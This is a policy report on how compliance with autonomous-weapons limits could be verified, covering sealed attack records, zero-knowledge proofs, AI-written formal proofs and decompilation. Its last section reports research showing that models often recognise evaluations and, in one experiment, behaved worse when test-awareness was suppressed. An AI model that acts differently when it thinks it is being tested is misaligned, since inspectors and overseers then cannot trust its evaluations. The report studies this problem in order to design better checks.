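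If inspectors could identify the software on a drone, random checks would help detect a state that had put forbidden software on only some of its drones. If 3% of a large stock contained it, a random check of 100 drones would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a state could keep every drone compliant in peacetime and update them all on the first night of a war, so even accurate inspections beforehand would give no warning.

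One solution would be to lock each model permanently to its weapon, but that would rule out the fast updates that armies need in wartime. Another would be to use chips that run only model versions licensed by an inspection body. Harack and colleagues say that reliable licensing systems for chips do not yet exist. Even if they did, an army at war would be very reluctant to wait for foreign inspectors to approve an urgent correction.

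Inspectors could also look for the testing that an update requires. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing in autonomous mode, which would be difficult to hide on a large scale. They propose combining technical records with national intelligence and routine inspections of the places where states develop, test and store such weapons. Their argument about testing is more convincing for robotic warships than for quadcopters, because an army that flies thousands of piloted drones a day could test a new mode on a few of them without attracting attention.

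People who work on the software may be better sources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. Three rely on features of the chips or on monitoring equipment attached to them, and would be hard to adapt to the single small computer in a drone. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which could all apply to weapons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods for checking limits on AI research, including sting operations.

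If the army asked an engineer to write a secret attack mode, the engineer might report it, but would risk a treason charge in wartime. Baker and colleagues also caution that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Only a few programmers might need to know about an update for a small drone.

### Sealed records

Because they thought software inspection was unworkable, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each attack afterwards. Their treaty would require a person to select every target and order every attack, with exceptions for some defences that have to react within seconds. States would record how people used their remotely operated weapons:

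1. When the operator selects a target and orders an attack, the control station records the video on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander.
2. The state keeps the record. A device with a publicly known design, called a "glass box", stores only the record's hash and the time of the order.
3. The station sends the hash and time to another glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
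4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to collect the hashes and check the boxes.
5. If they have doubts about an attack, they ask the state for the full record and calculate its hash again.

If the hashes match, the state has not altered the record since the glass box sealed it. The recorded times must also show that the order came before the shot.

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024), a later version of the proposal, would let inspectors check randomly chosen attacks as well as ones that look suspicious. They would wait until the information no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. If 1% of the recorded attacks broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation.

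Altmann believes the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. Storage should be manageable for short flights. A minute of ordinary video takes about 40 megabytes, so one-minute records of a million attacks would need about 40 terabytes, or a few hard drives. Harack and colleagues are more concerned about weapons that operate alone for months. They also suggest combining many hashes into one daily code, so that inspectors cannot work out how many weapons an army is using.

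For drones that destroy themselves, the control station would calculate both hashes from data the drone sends before impact, provided jamming does not block the transmission. The scheme is therefore better suited to a rule that people must order every attack than to one that allows autonomous attacks within limits. For the second kind of rule, a glass box could seal each mission's limits before launch.

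A hash protects a false record as well as a true one. A state could let software choose the target and have an operator press a button only so that it appears on the video, or feed invented data into the console before the glass box seals it. Operators who approved every suggestion would also produce records that appeared valid, although the video would show how long they had looked at the target.

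Weapons without glass boxes are a bigger gap. The proposal requires states to register every remotely operated weapon, which for Ukraine alone would mean about 27,000 drones a day. Inspectors would have to learn about an unrecorded attack from another source and then ask for the missing record. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. That would be valuable here because a state that could not produce a record would have broken the rules even if nobody could prove how its drone had found the target.

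### Evidence from the battlefield

Investigators who reach the site of an attack can collect evidence without the attacker's consent. As in the example of the two quadcopters, this evidence may indicate that a drone steered itself without establishing who chose the target.

Altmann suggests two further signs of autonomy. The first is a reaction too fast for a human operator. People take roughly a quarter of a second to respond to something on a screen, and the video link adds a delay. A piloted drone might turn towards a vehicle a tenth of a second after the vehicle appears because it was already turning, but this could not plausibly happen fifty times in a row. The second sign is an attack by more independent groups of drones than the available operators could control.

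It can be hard to establish whether an attack was autonomous. CESCUBE's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems and the governance deficit* describes the Kargu-2 attacks in Libya as only potentially autonomous. Even a complete drone from the scene might show only that it had an autonomous mode, not that its crew had used it.

If a memory chip survived the attack, investigators could use hashes to compare its software with the version the state had declared. A mismatch would be strong evidence of an undeclared change, provided they could show that nobody had altered the chip after the attack.

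### Keeping designs secret

At the United Nations in September 2026, Turkey put on record a reservation about source code, training data and "proprietary technologies". No clause in the expert group's published drafts explicitly required states to share any of these, but the reservation would make it harder to argue later that a general duty, such as accountability, implied a right to inspect software.

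The concern is reasonable, because an enemy with a copy of a targeting model could test millions of paint patterns against it on a computer. Harack and colleagues write that almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an adversary develop countermeasures. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who describe a trade-off in arms control in which the openness needed to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses the other side could exploit in a war.

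This problem is older than AI. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Scientists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each number also reflected a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

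Inspectors can sometimes answer a narrow question without seeing a design. Under the INF Treaty, they used radiation detectors to distinguish missile types by their neutron emissions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

A zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, might do something similar for software. A state could give inspectors the hash of its targeting model and then receive test images from them. It could then prove that the model with that hash had passed the test, while keeping the weights secret.

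Such proofs are slow for large models. Baker and colleagues give a figure of 803 seconds to prove one run of Llama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters. Proving 30,000 runs one after another would take about nine months. A drone's image classifier can be hundreds of times smaller, so computing time is probably not the main obstacle.

The proof would not show that the approved model was in the drone, or that the test images resembled the battlefield. If inspectors chose the images and saw each answer, they would learn which disguises worked, so the proof should reveal only the overall result. Somebody would still have to set the pass mark because, as Daley points out, a zero-knowledge protocol cannot determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

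A trusted third party could run the test instead. The state would bring its encrypted model to a neutral facility, the inspectors would bring secret test images, and the facility's computer would release only a pass or a fail. Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear that anyone can build a facility that both sides would trust. The state would want to check that the test program wasn't designed to steal the model, while the inspectors would want to keep the test images secret so that the state could not train its model on them. Using a small team of neutral experts would be simpler, but the experts would learn military secrets and might pass them on.

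Daley recommends that the inspected state be able to check what a monitoring system has collected, kept and disclosed. The glass boxes would make this relatively easy, because their design is public and they store only hashes and times.

### What anyone has tried

Researchers have proposed many more methods than governments have tried. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and notes that one source lists up to a hundred measures. The public record contains only partial precedents for checking autonomous weapons.

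| Method | Closest use on real weapons | What no government has publicly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Code and model inspection | Armed forces review their own weapons' software | Letting a rival's inspectors examine targeting software |
| Hashes and attestation | None reported for arms control; phones and cloud computers use them | Proving to another state which model a weapon is running |
| Observed trials | Armed forces test their own weapons | Trials for foreign inspectors to verify a limit on autonomy |
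| Sealed attack records | Armed forces record remotely controlled attacks | Giving an outside body hashes of those records |
| Investigation after an attack | Ukraine examined the Russian V2U; a UN panel studied attacks in Libya | Conclusive proof that software selected the target in a particular attack |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | None reported for targeting software | Proving a targeting model's test results to a rival |

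Research on verification is still at an early stage. iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a short paper by an expert panel, discusses possible solutions but does not propose a full verification system. In 2024 Altmann wrote that the sealed records still needed development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat.

Some verification methods may develop faster outside autonomous weapons control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that export controls could be used to test tools for wider AI agreements. One tool measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server, since a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. It could show that a chip had left its declared data centre, but not that someone had put it in a weapon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production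 sites as highly feasible within two to four years, but lists privacy concerns and a lack of political will as likely major barriers.

Governments could begin testing verification methods before they agree on a treaty. Altmann points to joint exercises on nuclear disarmament, such as one in which Britain and Norway practised verifying the dismantling of a mock warhead. Daley cites the scientists who spent two decades developing methods for monitoring nuclear tests. States later used these methods in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is changing too quickly for such a long programme and recommends short, repeated trials.

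Two governments could run a small exercise by fitting glass boxes to twenty piloted quadcopters that use open-source software and so contain no military secrets. One team would fly them and let the software choose the target on some flights. A second team would try to identify those flights from the sealed records.

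## How more capable AI changes what can be checked

Any verification method that governments test now will soon have to work on drones with better processors and software. Some of the same progress will give inspectors better tools. Researchers have measured much of the technical change but very little of its effect on arms control, so most conclusions about which rules will become easier or harder to check are inferences.

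### Smaller and faster processors

*A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) compiles speed tests of image-recognition models on small processors. The table gives its figures for the smallest version of YOLOv8, a free program that finds objects in an image and draws a box around each.

| Hardware | Images per second |
|---|---|
| Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer from 2019 | 9.6 |
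| Jetson Orin Nano, its successor from 2023 | 62.5 |
| Hailo-8 AI chip with a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer | 13.2 |
| Hailo-8 with a desktop computer (manufacturer's figure) | 1,036 |

The newer Nvidia computer is 6.5 times as fast as the older one. The Hailo results are a reason to be cautious about manufacturers' figures, because the same chip was almost 80 times slower with the Raspberry Pi. The Raspberry Pi apparently could not prepare the images and process the results quickly enough.

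Hardware in this class draws 5 to 25 watts, which a small drone can supply. A detector designed for aerial images processed 24.3 images a second on an Orin Nano and drew 11.4 watts, according to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026). A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would travel just over a metre between images, and ten minutes of detection would use about 2% of a 100-watt-hour battery.

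The simplest chips are still too slow. Microcontrollers, the tiny processors in household appliances, took between 1.3 and 12.8 seconds to process each image in their most accurate configurations. Even at 1.3 seconds, a drone flying at about 100 kilometres per hour would travel 36 metres between images. But better software can make up some of the difference. Le and colleagues cite an image classifier that took 7.8 seconds per image on one microcontroller with a common software library, and 0.34 seconds on the same chip with a library designed for small memories. An army could therefore improve its drones through software alone, without buying new parts that customs officers might notice.

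Accuracy has improved much less than speed. On the Hailo chip, the 2023 version of the smallest YOLO detector scored 36.4% on a standard test, and the newest version tested scored 37.4%. But faster chips let a drone run a larger model, and a medium-sized YOLOv8 scored 49.2% on the same chip at 67 images a second. These tests did not measure navigation, and they used everyday photographs, so they are weak evidence of how often a drone would confuse a tractor with a tank.

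Cheaper, smaller processors mainly undermine platform rules that treat a component as a sign of autonomy, and components were already weak evidence of it. Such processors do not affect a limit on the size of all armed drones or on where an army may release them.

### Coding agents and open models

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct software from plain instructions, and researchers already use them to develop drone software. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a project in which researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to write the control software, then directed AI agents that ran the test campaigns. The researchers reviewed the code themselves and checked every reported result against records such as flight telemetry.

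*AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026) tested whether language models could turn ordinary requests into complete drone missions. The models were given a list of available commands, flight limits and current information about the drone and its surroundings. The best models succeeded in all 25 runs of five missions that required analysing what the drone sensed. They combined existing navigation and sensing services, which is easier than writing those services from scratch. Astu and Simmhan caution that simply asking a model for a program remains unreliable.

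Neither project built a weapon, but an army that already flies piloted drones could probably use similar tools to add a search mode with fewer specialists. Two programmers with a coding agent may be able to do work that once took a department, which would make whistleblower programmes and staff interviews less useful because fewer people would know about the work. Agents can also run many tests in simulation, which satellites cannot detect, although the army would still need some real flights.

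A company that sells access to a coding model may have records of what a customer asked the model to write. An army can avoid creating those records by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag was six to seven months on cyber tasks and about seven on a test of visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six on tests with public ones.

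None of these tests measures skill at writing drone software, but they give a rough idea of how long a supplier's restrictions can delay an army. If a company refused to let armies use its newest model to develop autonomous weapons, they might wait less than a year for an open model of similar ability.

### Choosing targets in a data centre

When a general-purpose model helps plan strikes, the most important software may run far from the weapon. Suppose a model in a data centre recommends a building as a target, an officer approves it and a missile flies to the coordinates. An inspector who took the missile apart would find only ordinary guidance software. Rules on platforms would miss the program that proposed the target, and so would rules that cover only the software on the weapon.

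This could help inspectors, because data centres are large and stay in one place, and methods for monitoring their chips are more advanced than methods for inspecting drones. But inspectors could confirm that a chip ran a language model without learning whether the model was used to plan strikes or for civilian work.

Planning also needs little computing power. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that it reads. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a target file of 10,000 tokens, that is

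2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations

An Nvidia H200 running at 30% of its rated speed would read the file in about seven seconds, and a thousand such files in under two hours. Writing the recommendations would take longer, but the whole job would be a tiny part of the workload of a data centre with thousands of chips.

Targeting software may not stay in data centres. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. If that continues, a computer in a command vehicle could soon do planning that now requires a data centre. A rule requiring officers to record why they approved each target would still apply, because it does not depend on where the software runs.

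### Jamming and the speed of combat

Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) reports that pilots in Ukraine still fly their drones by hand, but that because of jamming, neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. In August, an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment told the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal that drones can increasingly finish a mission after Russian jamming cuts the link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that by late October dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone it describes as autonomous, and that Russia is also deploying AI-enabled drones.

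These reports are good evidence that more drones are being guided without a link, but weaker evidence that software is choosing the targets, because a pilot can choose one before the link fails. Valle's article suggests that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. An army can obey a rule that a person must select each target even when jamming prevents a crew from recalling a drone, though it will lose some attacks when the link fails before anyone has selected a target.

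Faster attacks increase the pressure to automate target selection itself. Suppose 60 drones attack a base within two minutes, and an operator needs ten seconds to judge each one. One operator can judge 12, so the base needs five. If the attack takes 30 seconds, the base needs 20. The commander may prefer to let the software choose targets, and this may be fairly safe if no civilian aircraft are nearby.

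The argument is weaker for attacks on the ground, because some targets, such as bridges, don't move, and an attacker can often choose when to strike. Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, but that is a forecast, and nobody has published measurements of how often speed forces armies to remove human approval. Limits on area, duration and target types can still work despite jamming and the speed of combat, because a commander sets them before launch.

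### What a machine-checked proof covers

The most impressive new tool for inspectors is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, rather than only for the inputs tried in a test. Such proofs used to take a lot of labor. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

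Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, works:

1. It starts with a test program that the library's developers already use to feed the library arbitrary data.
2. It compiles the library and the test into one program, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
3. Software automatically generates the theorem that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.
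4. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long. If it finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the new version.
5. An independent program checks every step of the proof.

Nobody has to trust Claude, because the checker would reject a faulty proof. This could be very useful between rival states, since an inspector could accept a proof written by the other side's AI.

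However, a correct proof may cover less than it appears to. Lim and colleagues constructed an example in which a test program uses a library to open a file, read from it once and close it. The proof that this never crashes is valid, but the library has a bug that appears only on the second read. A program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file will read 16 bytes past the end. Similarly, a proof about a drone might cover missions with one search and one attack, but miss a fault that appears when the drone breaks off an attack and searches again. For 29 libraries, Lim and colleagues have published broader test programs that allow any legitimate sequence of calls, though they expect proofs about these programs to be much harder.

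Proving that software recognises targets correctly is harder for a more basic reason, which is that no one has an exact definition of which arrangements of pixels show a tank. As Wayne (2026) puts it in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Engineers can exactly define memory safety, which means that a program uses only the memory it is entitled to use, but a memory-safe classifier could still label buses as tanks.

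Researchers can prove some things about image classifiers, for instance that no small change in brightness will alter the answer for a particular picture. But such a proof does not show that the answer is right, or what the classifier will do with a different picture. Proofs are better suited to the ordinary code around the classifier.

| Claim about a drone | Can engineers state it exactly? | What a proof would take for granted |
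|---|---|---|
| The software never uses memory it should not | Yes | The chip behaves like the mathematical model of it |
| The software never arms the charge without a signed command | Yes | Only a human operator can sign, and no other circuit can arm the charge |
| The drone never starts an attack outside the permitted area | Yes, using its measured position | Nobody is faking the navigation signal |
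| The classifier flags only tanks | No | No complete proof is possible without a definition |

A dishonest owner could also prove a meaningless statement. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives the example of a condition that is true for every input, which a proof checker will accept. A state could define the "permitted area" as the whole world and then truthfully prove that its drone never leaves it. Inspectors would therefore have to write the definitions or read them carefully. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that deciding what to specify is now the bottleneck, as AI makes proofs easier to produce.

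The method is also limited to programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors, while a drone usually runs several tasks at once, often on other chips. The theorem applies to one exact version of the program, so whoever checks the proof needs access to that version. A secretive army would probably insist that the check take place at a neutral facility. But if AI could produce a new proof overnight, inspectors might be able to keep up with frequent updates to the ordinary code.

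The best early use of software proofs may be in the inspectors' own equipment. A glass box, the device that would seal records of attacks, has a public design and a short, precisely defined job. It would also need strong protection from hacking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A proof that the box's software has no such security flaws would make the sealed records more trustworthy and make it easier to check compliance with human-control rules that rely on them.

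### Reading a recovered weapon

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, discarding most names and comments. Decompilation tries to reverse this. An expert may need weeks to work out what a large program does, and AI can help by suggesting what each part is for. Investigators can check a reconstruction by recompiling it and comparing its behaviour with the original's. The Anthropic project is indirect evidence that this approach could work on weapons, because its proofs concerned compiled code.

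If investigators could read a recovered drone's software, they might find the code that lets it mark a vehicle when no pilot has, its list of target types, and the score it requires for a match. This would help them check compliance with rules based on what a weapon can do, including the definition agreed in Geneva, but not with rules about how a crew used it.

Decompilation would not explain the trained model, but investigators could run the model on thousands of pictures and see what it flags. They might need an identical chip, because manufacturers of AI chips use different software to convert models for their hardware, as Le and colleagues explain. The owner can also defend against inspection with simple measures, such as encrypting the memory or programming the drone to erase it before impact. As far as is publicly known, investigators have not yet used AI decompilation to prove that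 a weapon selected its own target.

### Satellite images and purchase records

AI can search far more satellite images than human analysts can, which should make limits on warships, missile launchers and large drones easier to check. It will help much less with checking limits on small drones. The best commercial satellites show details about 30 centimetres across, so a quadcopter of that size would fill roughly one pixel. Better software cannot recover the drone's design from one pixel or show whether a person chooses its targets.

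Purchase records may be more useful. Suppose software screens 50,000 companies, of which 20 secretly supply a banned weapons programme. If it detects 90% of the suppliers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 18 suppliers and about 500 innocent companies. Inspectors could visit about 520 companies much more easily than 50,000, if they have the legal right to do so. Such searches could support export controls and limits on production, but factories that make piloted drones buy many of the same parts as those that make autonomous ones.

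### Models that recognise a test

Inspectors who test a planning system may also have to consider whether it behaves differently during tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

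There is some evidence that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was being tested, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. Nobody has published a similar experiment on a system that recommends military targets.

The problem applies to systems built on advanced general-purpose models. A drone's small image classifier turns pixels into scores and has no comparable ability to infer why it was given an image.

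Inspectors could mix test cases into a planning system's ordinary work, using old target files with a few altered facts. If recent images in a file showed that a barracks had become a school, and the model still recommended striking the building, inspectors would learn something about how it handles real files. The test would require access to a working military system, which few armies would give even an ally.
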